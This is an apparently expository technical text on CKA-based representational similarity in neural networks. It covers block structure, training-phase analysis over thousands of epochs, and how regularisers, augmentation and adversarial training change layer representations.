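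Jacobs and colleagues tested whether the layers in a square perform the same computation, since similar activations alone don't imply this. They built a network in which a few layers run repeatedly, one for each bright square, and trained it to reproduce the activations of DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, at every depth. DINOv2 scored 84.5% on ImageNet, while the network scored 81.2% with two repeated layers and 83.0% with three. They also swapped layers within DINOv2 itself. Accuracy held when the replacement came from the same square, but a layer from a different square ruined the model. The swap test is more persuasive because it uses the original layers without retraining them.

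The stronger claim, that the transformer reuses a small set of computations, is less certain. The imitation with three repeated layers did less well at labelling every pixel of an image, scoring 43.0 against 47.5 for the original and 44.6 for a smaller DINOv2. Each repeated layer also received a learned signal for the depth it was imitating, so it didn't do exactly the same thing each time. In smaller experiments, Jacobs and colleagues found that untrained transformers were even easier to imitate than trained ones, so some of the apparent reuse must come from the architecture.

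Stochastic depth, a training method that skips layers at random, made the layers of these transformers more similar and easier to imitate. Shake-Shake, which also adds randomness to the layers, had removed the squares from ResNets. The two results may be compatible, because skipping layers forces neighbouring layers to work with each other's inputs, which plausibly makes them alike, while the ResNet squares came from a dominant direction. "Block structure" may refer to different things in two papers, so comparing them requires checking which score each used.

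### Blocks in language models

In language models, a close counterpart to the dominant images is the marker that many models place before the first word of a text. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, report that the length of this token's activation vector rises by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the middle layers. Let M be the squared length of this vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. They prove that the largest eigenvalue of the uncentred Gram matrix is at least M + αR, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors lie along the same line. When M is far larger than R, one direction therefore accounts for most of the total squared length.

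They measured this compression rather than CKA, but it implies a high CKA between the layers where it occurs. If a text has 100 ordinary tokens and a first token whose vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, with one row per token, then M is 10,000 times R. Any two layers in which this holds have a CKA above 0.999, whatever the vectors of the other 100 tokens are. The heatmap then has a bright square over the middle layers that depends only on the first token.

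An intervention in LLaMA3 8B confirms that the dominant direction comes from the first token. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed one feed-forward layer's contribution to that token, its vector stayed within twice the length of the others and the compression disappeared. In two Pythia models, which have public training checkpoints, the long first-token vector and the compression appeared together around step 1,000 of 143,000. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces the vector's sudden growth to a single layer, after which the vector is highly consistent across texts. The edge of the bright square should fall at that layer.

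Leaving the first token out of the matrix is equivalent to removing the dominant images. If each row is instead an average over a text's tokens, the first token's effect depends on whether the texts have the same length. In these models, a token can't draw on later tokens, so the first token, which is the same marker in every text, always has the same activations. If all texts have the same length, it adds the same amount to every average, and centring removes it. If their lengths differ, it makes up a larger share of the average in short texts, and the dominant direction may reflect little more than text length.

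*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a language model's CKA map looks much the same on different datasets but differs between models. The paper concludes that the layers where representations change abruptly are an intrinsic property of the model. A dominant first token would produce the same stability, so it's worth recomputing such maps without that token. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) provides evidence for stages that doesn't depend on CKA. It uses cosine similarity and finds three phases in three architectures, and the pattern vanishes when the layers are shuffled.

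Engineers use these squares to modify models. *Loop to Look Better* (2026) uses CKA maps of the image-processing part of vision-language models to choose which layers to run repeatedly, then compares that choice with other ranges of layers. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) merges similar layers to compress language models, and argues that the full map reveals groups that comparisons of neighbouring layers miss. It describes high CKA as capturing functional equivalence between layers.

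A bright square is a reasonable place to look for layers to merge or remove, but only testing the modified model can show whether it still works. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) removed half the layers from language models and tested them on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. CKA between the hidden states of the pruned and original models remained high, but the pruned models answered no better than chance. The information needed to choose an answer can evidently account for too little of the variance in the hidden states to affect CKA.

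## One layer compared with itself across 4,000 epochs

Within-model maps can look stable while every layer is still changing, so tracking a layer through training requires comparing it with itself at different epochs. In a study first posted in 2024, Sharon and Dar trained a ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 12 blocks, for 4,000 epochs each. That is more than ten times as long as the ResNet-110 run in which Nguyen and colleagues tracked block structure. Sharon and Dar drew a separate epoch-by-epoch map for each layer they examined.

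### Training far past the point of perfect fit

Most runs used CIFAR-10, either with its true labels or with 20% of the training labels wrong. A network can learn a wrong label only by memorising that image. Sharon and Dar also trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. They shrank the Tiny ImageNet images to 32 × 32 pixels.

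The networks were large enough to fit every training label, including the wrong ones. Sharon and Dar call this perfect fitting. Most people would stop training around this point or well before it, but here training continued for hundreds or thousands more epochs.

The learning rate stayed constant throughout, so abrupt changes in the maps can't be due to changes in the rate. A drop in the learning rate can make a settled layer start changing again, as Wang and colleagues saw in their 56-layer ResNet. Ordinary training nearly always lowers the rate, however, so the phases may have different lengths or boundaries in practice.

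Sharon and Dar split their 2,048 CIFAR-10 test images into four batches of 512, computed CKA on each and averaged the scores. Using more images made no significant difference. Batches this small would be a serious problem with the ordinary CKA formula, since the first layer of a ResNet-18 has 65,536 neurons when flattened. But their code builds on torch-cka, which uses the unbiased version, so the small batches probably don't explain the bright areas.

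Saving a ResNet-18 after every epoch took about 170 gigabytes, and computing the CKA maps for one model took roughly 15 hours on six GPUs. The storage and computing time required may be why the first version of the study trained only one network for most settings. It covers several widths and three levels of label noise, but does not measure how much the position of a phase boundary varies between random seeds.

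### Reading a row, a square and a distant bright area

Both axes of these maps show training time on a logarithmic scale, so epochs 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 each take up the same length. The first ten epochs fill 28% of each axis, and the last 3,000 fill 17%. Epoch 0, the randomly initialized network, can't be plotted on a logarithmic scale and has to be added at the edge.

The layer with two neurons from the dog and car example can illustrate what to look for. Suppose it has the activations of checkpoint A at epoch 0, of B at epoch 10 and of C at epoch 30. By epoch 4,000 its first neuron follows 2u₁ and its second follows 3u₂, so the difference between grass and snow is again the larger of the two patterns. The CKA map is then:

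| Epoch | 0 | 10 | 30 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| **10** | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| **30** | 0.22 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| **4,000** | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In the row for epoch 0, similarity falls from 1.00 to 0.22 and then climbs to 0.95, so the layer moved away from its random start and later came back towards it. Comparing only neighbouring epochs would show that the layer was changing but wouldn't reveal this return.

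A bright square on the diagonal, like the one for epochs 10 and 30, marks a period in which the layer changed little. If two bright squares meet at a corner and the cells beside that corner are dark, the layer changed quickly between the two periods. A bright area far from the diagonal, like the 0.95 in the corner of this map, means that two distant periods have similar representations even though the layer looked different in between.

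The logarithmic axis can also create a bright square when a layer changes at a constant speed. For example, if the layer's similarity to itself is 1 − d/2,000 for two epochs d apart, any two of the first 200 epochs score above 0.90 and form a bright square covering 64% of each side of the map. The layer's speed doesn't change at epoch 200. The square looks large only because the first 5% of training fills most of the axis. Its edge would be soft, whereas a real change of speed leaves a sharp edge. A bright square late in training is better evidence that a layer has slowed down, because the axis compresses thousands of epochs into a small space there.

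### Three phases, one of them with a hand-drawn edge

Sharon and Dar divide training into three phases. In the first, the network learns general patterns that apply to many images. In the second, it memorises the examples that don't fit those patterns. With label noise, these are mainly mislabelled images, but even a clean dataset has atypical images, such as a bird photographed from an odd angle. The third phase begins when the network fits all its training data, but its representations keep changing.

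The boundary between the second and third phases comes from the training error, which doesn't depend on a similarity index. The first boundary is less secure because Sharon and Dar placed it by hand using the maps, so the maps aren't independent evidence that a new phase starts there. People also readily see edges in gradual shading, and a logarithmic axis creates more apparent edges.

In the runs with wrong labels, a network that had learned every correct label and memorised none of the wrong ones would have a training error of about 20%. Tracking the error on the mislabelled images separately would show when memorisation starts, and we could then check whether the maps have an edge at that epoch. Clean data has no such marker because nobody has listed the atypical images in advance, so the case for a distinct memorisation phase is weaker there.

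The test error gives some independent support. The error of the ResNet-18 trained with 20% wrong labels fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. The deeper layers changed more during training in runs with this pattern than in runs without it.

Sharon and Dar also trained a linear probe on each layer at many epochs and measured its test error. Only the probe on the last of the ResNet's four stages showed a strong double descent. If the harm from memorising wrong labels were spread through the network, the probes on earlier layers should have shown a strong double descent too. This result doesn't depend on CKA or on where boundaries are drawn, and is the study's best evidence that memorisation mostly affects the deeper layers.

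### The optimiser and the architecture

The phases are easier to tell apart in networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) than in those trained with Adam. This may be because Adam's steps shrink less than SGD's when errors become rare and gradients get smaller. SGD changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a gradient 100 times smaller gives a step 100 times smaller. Adam divides by a running average of the gradient's recent size, which largely cancels the reduction. Once the network fits the training data perfectly, a layer trained with SGD may therefore almost stop changing and leave a clear bright square on the heatmap, while a layer trained with Adam continues to drift.

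Adam and SGD also ran at different learning rates, however. On SVHN, for instance, Adam used 0.0001 and SGD used 0.001. The same learning rate has different effects under different optimisers, so setting the rates equal wouldn't make the comparison fair either. Morcos and colleagues' 200 networks had already clustered by learning rate alone. A sweep of learning rates for each optimiser would show how much of the contrast comes from the optimisers themselves.

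The difference between architectures is clearer. In the vision transformer, the layers change at the same time, so the edges of the squares line up from one layer's map to the next. In the ResNet, layers at different depths change at different times. The phases are also more distinct in the transformer.

The transformer's layers may appear to change together partly because its skip connections carry a larger share of the signal than those in a ResNet. If the first block's output changes abruptly, the change appears in all 12 maps, even if the later blocks themselves haven't changed. Drawing the maps from each block's update alone, before it is added to the skip connection, would distinguish layers that learn at the same time from layers that only pass along the same change.

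### A first layer that drifts back towards random

At the end of training, the first convolutional layer of the ResNet-18 trained with Adam was more similar to its random starting state than to its state at the best early-stopping epoch, when the network did best on test images. This appears in the map as a bright area far from the diagonal, like the corner in the small example.

The layer seems to have come to resemble random filters in general, rather than its own starting state in particular. In a run with wrong labels, Sharon and Dar compared the layer with a second random initialisation that wasn't used in the training. Its CKA with this unrelated initialisation followed nearly the same curve as its CKA with its own starting state, and was only 1% to 3% lower.

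The likely reason is that random filters largely preserve the similarity between images already present in the pixels. The trained layer's arrangement of the images may have moved closer to that of the pixels, which would mean that the layer changes this arrangement less late in training than at its best epoch. Adding the raw pixels to the map as an extra row would test this explanation.

Earlier work found that the filters of trained first layers were very different from random ones. Sharon and Dar attribute the disagreement to the length of training, since the earlier work stopped training after about 200 epochs, roughly when perfect fitting began. That work also measured the filters rather than the similarity of their outputs, so both results could be right.

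The return shows that the final network is a good reference for checkpoint-to-final maps only if training stopped at a sensible point. With epoch 4,000 as the reference, the first layer scores higher before any training than at its best epoch. A reader who took similarity to the final state as a measure of progress would conclude that training had made the layer worse and then repaired it.

Nearly all these runs lacked explicit regularisation, an added pressure to keep the network simple. The exception in the first version is a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels using Adam with a weight decay of 0.001, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. Sharon and Dar present it as a single example and leave regularised training to later work.

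Weight decay matters most for the third phase. Without it, only the small remaining loss changes the weights after perfect fit, and the network can reduce that loss by becoming more confident in answers that are already right. Weight decay also constantly pulls the weights toward zero, so when it is used, the late part of the map reflects both processes. One run with weight decay isn't enough to show how the late drift depends on the strength of that pull, which matters because most networks in practical use have some regularisation.

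### Comparing decision regions

Because CKA has known faults, Sharon and Dar added a second measure based on linear probes. For each layer and epoch, they froze the network up to that layer and trained a linear probe to classify the images from the layer's activations. The probe divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class it predicts. They reasoned that if two epochs have similar representations, their probes should divide the space in similar ways.

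To compare the regions, they picked three training images at random and took the flat plane that passes through all three in pixel space. They laid a grid of 2,500 points on the plane, each of which is itself an image, usually a blend of the three. They did this for 500 planes and asked both probes to classify every point. The decision-region similarity (DRS) of epochs t and t′ is the share of points on which the two probes agree:

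DRS(t, t′) = (1/500) Σⱼ (1/2,500) Σₓ [ probeₜ(x) = probeₜ′(x) ]

The inner sum runs over the grid points x of plane j, and the bracket is 1 if the two predictions match and 0 if they don't. A score of 0.8 means the probes predicted the same class for 1 million of the 1.25 million points.

Two probes can agree by chance, so the effective minimum of this scale is above 0. If both picked uniformly at random among ten classes, they would agree on about a tenth of the points, and they would agree more often if both favoured the same class. Training a probe also involves some randomness, so two probes trained separately on the same layer at the same epoch wouldn't agree on every point. Their score would be the right maximum for judging the other cells, since a map's diagonal is 1 only because each probe is compared with itself.

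The DRS maps mostly agree with the CKA maps. The deeper ResNet layers again changed more when double descent occurred, and the transformer behaved differently from the ResNet. The first ResNet layer also moved towards its random state as the network approached perfect fit and for a time afterwards.

CKA and DRS both show the first layer becoming similar to its random state again, but only CKA shows it still similar at the end of training. Under DRS, the similarity was temporary, and the layer was different again by the end. DRS also varied over a wider range than CKA for this layer.

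CKA gives little weight to low-variance directions, as Ding and colleagues showed in BERT, and this could explain the disagreement. A first layer could keep the same large-scale arrangement of images as random filters while its small components changed in ways that affected a probe's results. Both maps would then be correct, but the layer would "return to random" only in its largest components.

The DRS score has its own weakness, because every probe trained for ten epochs at the same low learning rate. If a layer's activations grow during training, a probe on a later checkpoint can learn more in those ten epochs than a probe on an earlier one, and the two may produce different regions for that reason alone. Sharon and Dar point out that DRS in principle ignores uniform scaling, but this requires probes that have finished learning. The blended images are also odd inputs, unlike anything a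 network has to classify in normal use.

DRS also takes much more computation than CKA. One model's DRS maps took about three days on 12 graphics processors, nearly ten times the computation of the CKA maps. For most purposes, computing DRS for a few epochs on either side of a suspected phase boundary would be enough.

### Layers grow apart as training proceeds

Tracking whether different layers become more or less alike during training requires a series of within-model maps. *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks* (2021) provides one for a 28-layer Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. It uses a variant of CKA that first describes each input's activations as a combination of a few other inputs' activations. After one epoch, when the network was about 35% accurate, a single bright square covered roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. The later maps come from epochs 31, 61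 and 100, by which time accuracy had reached 95%.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for 90 epochs. They computed the CKA between the four main groups of layers at each epoch, using six networks with different random starts. Similarity between early and late layers was high for the first few epochs, then fell to a low level and stayed there. Every pair of groups followed a similar course. After the fall, the first group was most similar to the second and least similar to the fourth, as is usual in a within-model map.

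They attribute this to the network being close to linear at the start, so the layers barely rearrange the inputs and can all learn the same crude features together. High CKA fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it. Skip connections with small updates would give high scores whether or not the updates were linear, and so would wide random layers that roughly preserve the distances between images. A direct test would measure how well a linear function predicts a late layer's activations from an early layer's.

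The crude features they have in mind are class-selective neurons, which respond much more to one class than to the others. These neurons became common throughout the network in the first epoch, then less common over the next few epochs in all but the last group of layers. Ranadive and colleagues tested whether the early increase mattered by penalizing selectivity in the first three groups. When the penalty applied from the start of training, accuracy was lower for as long as the penalty remained. When it began at epoch 1 or later, the network did almost as well as without it. When the penalty was removed after four epochs, the network eventually recovered.

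So early selectivity helps the network learn, at least in these ResNets. The early similarity between layers rises and falls at about the same time, but the experiment changed only selectivity, so it doesn't show whether the similarity helps too.

Selectivity had already risen after 2,000 batches of 128 images, about a fifth of the way through the first epoch. With one checkpoint per epoch, the whole rise would fall between the first two rows of a map.

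Similarity also falls during training in vision transformers. In *TGO-II*, Kapil and Upla (2026) trained ViT-Small/16 for 100 epochs on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They recorded the classification token for 1,000 validation images and averaged the similarity over all pairs of layers. The average fell quickly at first and then levelled off, whether measured by CKA or SVCCA.

They give the ordinary CKA formula, which would score unrelated random layers at about 0.28 with 384 neurons and 1,000 inputs. This bias grows as variance spreads over more directions, and their earlier analysis found that variance does spread this way during transformer training. The bias should therefore have raised the scores during training, so the real fall may be steeper than the measured one. A dominant direction shared by many layers at the start could also have inflated the early values, but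 this is unlikely to explain the whole fall because SVCCA, which weights all the directions it keeps equally, fell in parallel.

At the end of training, neighbouring layers were still highly similar. Layers 6 to 12 all closely resembled their neighbours, and the lowest score was between layers 4 and 5. Kapil and Upla suggest that this dip marks a transition between two stages of processing, but they call the idea speculative.

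The dip can be consistent with the finding of Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues that the classification token changes little in the first half of a transformer. The token starts out identical for every image, and CKA removes whatever all images have in common. An update that is small compared with the whole token can therefore account for most of the differences between images and lower CKA a good deal.

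In other networks too, layers can grow apart while each stays similar to its neighbours. In *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026) tracked the unbiased CKA between each layer and the next in fully connected networks, VGG networks and ResNets, and the scores were often uniformly high. But if every layer has a CKA of 0.95 with the next, four steps in the same direction reduce the CKA between the first and last of those layers to 0.30. An average over neighbouring pairs can therefore stay near 1 while the network's first and last layers become very different.

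Sciandra and colleagues wanted to find the depth at which a network stops extracting features and mostly sorts them into classes, so that they could remove the later layers during training. They located this point by comparing the spread of activations within classes with the spread between classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the point came after layer 7 on average, close to the lowest CKA scores, at layers 6 and 7. In the fully connected and VGG networks, the point and the lowest scores often didn't coincide. When most neighbouring scores are high, the lowest one may be only slightly below the rest, which makes it a poor guide to where to cut the network.

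## Comparing models trained with different regularisers

Regularisation is any change to training meant to improve performance on new data, and it usually makes the network fit its training data less closely. Nearly all the 4,000-epoch runs left it out. Networks trained with different regularisers can reach almost the same test accuracy, and a between-model map is one way to check whether they still differ internally, and at what depth.

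### What the regularisers change

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser common in language model training, the extra step is

w ← w − γλw

where γ is the learning rate and λ sets the strength. If γ is 0.001 and λ is 0.1, a common default, each step removes 0.01% of the weight. A weight with no gradient would fall to 37% of its size in 10,000 steps.

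Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, so the network can't rely on any one of them. In *Data Diversity as Implicit Regularization*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2024) note that in linear regression dropout amounts, on average, to a penalty on the squared weights that is heavier for weights on larger inputs. Dropout therefore overlaps with weight decay, at least in linear regression.

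Label smoothing and logit penalties act at the output. The output layer gives each of K classes a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1. Label smoothing replaces the target t, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, with

t′ = (1 − α)t + α/K

With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, the target is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others, so extreme confidence no longer minimises the training error. A logit penalty adds β‖z‖² to the training error, where z is the list of logits and β sets the penalty's strength.

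Data augmentation and adversarial training regularise a network by altering its training images. Augmentation crops, mirrors or otherwise changes them. Adversarial training makes the small change to each image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the altered images.

Regularisers that work in different ways can still have similar effects on a model's weights. Ba and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and tracked the eigenvalues of its weight matrices. Augmentation's effect on the eigenvalues was more like that of dropout than that of weight decay. This result doesn't show how the representations changed, because a layer's weights can change a lot while the CKA between its old and new representations stays at 1.

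### The seed baseline

Two networks trained with identical settings but different random seeds don't have a similarity score of 1. So a score of 0.8 between a network trained with dropout and one trained without it means little until we know the score between two networks trained without dropout from different seeds. This baseline has to use the same layer and evaluation inputs, because networks that differ only in seed are more similar in some layers than in others.

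The random seed can affect a model's representations more than the regulariser does. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026), which compares neural representations across subjects, reports a test of a CKA-based penalty at four strengths, including zero, with three seeds each. It attributes 57% to 69% of the variance in its representational measures to the seed and only 13% to 29% to the penalty. With only one network trained at each strength, the differences between networks would mostly have reflected the seed.

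A regulariser can change how much networks trained from different seeds differ, so regularised networks need their own baseline. Suppose that at some layer the similarity is 0.90 between two ordinary networks, 0.60 between two regularised networks, and 0.70 between an ordinary network and a regularised one. The regularised networks resemble each other even less than they resemble the ordinary ones, so the regulariser's main effect was to make the representation vary more between seeds. Comparing the 0.70 only with the 0.90 would suggest instead that the regulariser had led to a different representation.

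In *Exploring new ways*, Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that penalised similarity to a previously trained network at one chosen layer. Similarity also fell across most of the surrounding residual block. Two networks trained this way in separate runs were less similar to each other than to the original network.

The baseline can also rise. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), training each network on two tasks instead of one raised the CKA between networks trained on different tasks from as low as 0.48 to above 0.84. Networks trained on the same two tasks from different seeds scored at least 0.89, and that baseline also rose with the number of tasks. Shake-Shake and the principal-component penalty likewise made networks from different seeds more alike.

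More seeds help, but less than the number of pairs suggests. Five networks give ten pairs, but each network appears in four of them, so one odd network can lower four scores. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), a study of how training history affects a network, handles a related problem by treating networks that share a seed as one paired sample and resampling these pairs whole to estimate the uncertainty.

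### Nine objectives on ImageNet

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) made the most thorough CKA comparison of regularisers. They trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine objectives. Ordinary softmax training was the baseline, and four of the other objectives add a regulariser to it: label smoothing, dropout on the second-to-last layer, an extra penalty on the final layer's weights, or a logit penalty.

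The remaining four change how the network computes or scores its logits. Logit normalisation divides the vector of logits by its norm. Cosine softmax makes each logit the cosine of the angle between the image's activations and the class's weight vector. Sigmoid training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Squared error pulls the correct logit towards a fixed value and the others towards zero.

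For the heatmaps, Kornblith and colleagues took 18 networks, two per objective, and compared every block of each network with every block of the others. They used minibatch CKA on the ImageNet validation images, in batches of 1,500. Of the 153 pairs of networks, nine share an objective, which gives one seed baseline per objective.

The heatmaps comparing softmax networks with networks trained on each of the other objectives were all brightest along the diagonal, so layers at the same depth had the highest CKA similarity. Most of the diagonal was about as bright as in the seed baseline. Consistent differences between objectives appeared only from around block 13 of 16.

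One control compared two softmax networks trained from different seeds, to show how much the last blocks differ because of the seed alone. In those blocks, the diagonal was much brighter when both networks used softmax than when one used another objective.

The other control compared a trained softmax network with an untrained one whose normalisation layers had the correct averages for the training images. The images alone can make early layers look alike, so similarity between the early layers of networks trained with different objectives is evidence of similar learning only to the extent that it exceeds the similarity with an untrained network.

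Kornblith and colleagues found the same division between early and late layers without CKA, by measuring the proportion of activations above zero in each block. The proportions were broadly similar across objectives in the first three of the network's four stages and very different after that. In the second-to-last layer, 92.8% of activations were above zero with softmax, but fewer than 25% with logit normalisation, cosine softmax or squared error.

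The same comparison with Inception v3, an image network without skip connections, again showed differences only in the later layers. Skip connections therefore can't be the reason the early layers were similar.

The experiment doesn't show whether weight decay or dropout in earlier layers would also leave those layers unaffected, because all nine objectives act at the output and Kornblith and colleagues used the same general weight decay throughout. It also has only one baseline pair per objective, so there is no estimate of how much each baseline varies. The overall pattern is unlikely to be due to random seeds, since it holds across eight alternatives, but a small difference between two particular objectives could be.

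### Class separation and transfer

CKA locates the difference in the last blocks without identifying it. Kornblith and colleagues found that much of it was a matter of how tightly the second-to-last layer grouped the images of each class. They measured this as

R² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance overall)

where the distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their activations. R² is 0 if images of one class are as spread out as images in general, and 1 if all images of a class point in exactly the same direction. For a dataset with equally large classes, it equals the CKA, computed with cosine similarities, between the layer and the labels themselves.

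They also tested how useful the features were for other tasks by freezing each network, training a linear classifier on its second-to-last layer and measuring accuracy on eight other datasets. One was Stanford Cars, which requires telling apart 196 kinds of car.

| Objective | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation R² | Stanford Cars accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% |
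| Sigmoid | 77.9% | 0.427 | 56.1% |
| Dropout | 77.5% | 0.461 | 54.7% |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8% | 0.517 | 45.4% |
| Extra final-layer penalty | 77.7% | 0.572 | 50.3% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.601 | 48.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% |

Every alternative to softmax separated the ImageNet classes more and gave worse features for recognising cars. Cosine softmax gained 0.9 points on ImageNet but lost 23.6 on Stanford Cars. Across the objectives, the rank correlation between class separation and average accuracy on the other datasets was −0.93.

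The photographs of dogs and cars from the first section show why this would happen. Between checkpoints B and C, the difference between dogs and cars stays the same size while the difference between grass and snow shrinks by half, so the share of the variance that separates dogs from cars rises from 69% to 90%. That suits a classifier of dogs and cars but leaves a classifier of backgrounds with a weaker signal. The CKA between the two checkpoints is still 0.95.

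The nine objectives differ in many ways besides class separation, so the correlation alone is weak evidence of causation. A further experiment varied only the temperature of cosine softmax, which sets how far apart the cosines must be before the network becomes confident. Raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.05 increased R² from 0.236 to 0.634 and ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 77.6%, but reduced accuracy on Stanford Cars from 62.9% to 38.6%. Raising it to 0.08 did not improve ImageNet accuracy further, but increased R² to 0.770 and reduced Stanford Cars accuracy to 25.7%.

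The one exception among the eight datasets was a set of cat and dog breeds, where label smoothing did slightly better than softmax (92.9% against 92.0%). This also fits the explanation. Of the 37 breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes, so grouping ImageNet classes more tightly helps on this dataset.

When Kornblith and colleagues retrained the whole network on the new task, the original training objective had little effect on accuracy. Networks first trained with softmax and cosine softmax both reached 91.3% on Stanford Cars. The heatmaps suggest an explanation, since retraining changes the late layers most, and networks trained with different objectives had differed in those layers.

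Combining two of the output-layer methods gave no further gain in accuracy, which suggests they work in much the same way. Adding stronger data augmentation did help, raising accuracy from 77.0% to 77.7% with softmax and from 77.9% to 78.5% with sigmoid training. Class separation changed little, so augmentation evidently affects the network in a different way.

### Data augmentation, layer by layer

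Iceland and Kanan (2023), in *Understanding the Benefits of Image Augmentations*, measured where in a ResNet augmentation has its effect. For each of four architectures they trained two networks without augmentation, N₁ and N₂, and ten more, each with a different augmentation or combination. For a network A trained with augmentation, the impact on a layer is

impact = [ CKA(N₁, N₂) − ½( CKA(N₁, A) + CKA(N₂, A) ) ] / CKA(N₁, N₂)

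The formula accounts for the seed baseline. Suppose N₁ and N₂ score 0.90 against each other at some layer, and A scores 0.70 against one and 0.74 against the other, an average of 0.72. The impact is (0.90 − 0.72)/0.90, or 20%. An impact of zero means augmentation changed the layer no more than a new seed would. The impact is negative if A resembles N₁ and N₂, on average, more than they resemble each other.

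Because the impact is a proportion, the same percentage can come from very different gaps between the scores. A baseline of 0.40 and a cross score of 0.32 also give an impact of 20%, though they differ by only 0.08.

Iceland and Kanan trained ResNet-32 and ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 from random weights. Their ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 started from ImageNet weights and learned Tiny ImageNet. These are some of the average impacts over all convolutional layers, in per cent:

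| Augmentation | ResNet-32 | ResNet-56 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | −0.12 | 1.25 | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Flip and random crop | 1.83 | 2.94 | 4.56 | 3.05 |
| Solarising (inverting bright pixels) | −0.01 | 7.02 | 1.51 | 1.57 |
| AutoAugment (varied combinations) | 1.17 | 8.13 | 4.32 | 3.39 |
| Mixup (blending two images) | 7.26 | 3.28 | 16.91 | −0.14 |
| Cutmix (pasting part of one image into another) | 4.92 | 15.63 | 2.11 | 5.75 |

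Iceland and Kanan conclude that mixup and cutmix, which combine two images, affect networks considerably more than augmentations of a single image. The largest value in the table is poor support for this, because it comes from a ResNet-18 trained with mixup that was only 49.75% accurate, while the other nine networks trained with augmentation were all above 70%. Its training had gone wrong, and a network that has learned the task badly will differ from the baseline for that reason alone. Without that value, the conclusion rests mainly on the results for cutmix in ResNet-56 and mixup in ResNet-32.

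In the two networks that started from ImageNet weights, the deeper layers generally changed most. Iceland and Kanan suggest that the early layers already had general features and needed little change. In the networks trained from random weights, both early and deep layers changed. AutoAugment, cutmix and solarising considerably affected the first half of the layers.

The baseline for each architecture comes from a single pair of networks, N₁ and N₂, which limits what the layer-by-layer curves can show. Suppose pairs of unaugmented networks score 0.87 on average at some layer, but N₁ and N₂ score 0.90. A cross score of 0.85 then gives an impact of 5.6% instead of 2.3%. All ten augmentations use the same baseline, so the error raises all ten curves at that layer. Iceland and Kanan note that in the networks trained on CIFAR-10, the curves for quite different augmentations, such as flips and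 changes of hue, look alike. The shared baseline could produce this similarity even if the augmentations had no effect in common. Training three or four unaugmented networks per architecture would have shown how large these errors are.

The impact was also only weakly related to accuracy. Flips combined with random crops gave ResNet-32 its best accuracy, 92.0%, with an impact of 1.83%. Random brightness changes had an impact of 6.37% but gave an accuracy of only 82.4%. To better test whether a layer's change matters, Iceland and Kanan propose training with augmentation while that layer stays frozen and checking whether accuracy falls.

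### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a much larger difference than ordinary augmentation, and it reaches the early layers. For images x with labels y, small changes δ and a network f with weights θ, the objective is:

minimise over θ the average of max over δ of error( f(x + δ), y )

In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) mostly used 28-layer Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. The perturbation δ could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to see. After standard training, the widest network correctly classified 94.9% of unaltered test images but none of the adversarially altered ones. After adversarial training, it correctly classified 87.6% of the unaltered images and 44.2% of the altered ones.

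The within-model maps of the standard networks had clear block structure. With adversarial training, the blocks almost disappeared and layers far apart in the network became much more similar to each other. Allowing larger perturbations to the inputs during training strengthened the effect, while making the network up to eight times as wide changed the maps only slightly. Cianfarani and colleagues interpret this as a loss of specialisation, in which the layers differentiate less because the task has become harder relative to the network's capacity.

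A map that is bright almost everywhere could also be one large block, produced by a single dominant direction that all the layers share. Results from other indices make this less likely. Cianfarani and colleagues found that distant layers were more similar in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 than in a standard one under CKA, SVCCA and orthogonal Procrustes, and a single dominant direction affects SVCCA less than CKA. Removing the images with the largest activations and redrawing the maps would be a more direct test.

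Maps of the narrowest network varied little across three seeds. Block structure varies between seeds mainly in large networks, so this check doesn't show whether the widest network's maps are also consistent.

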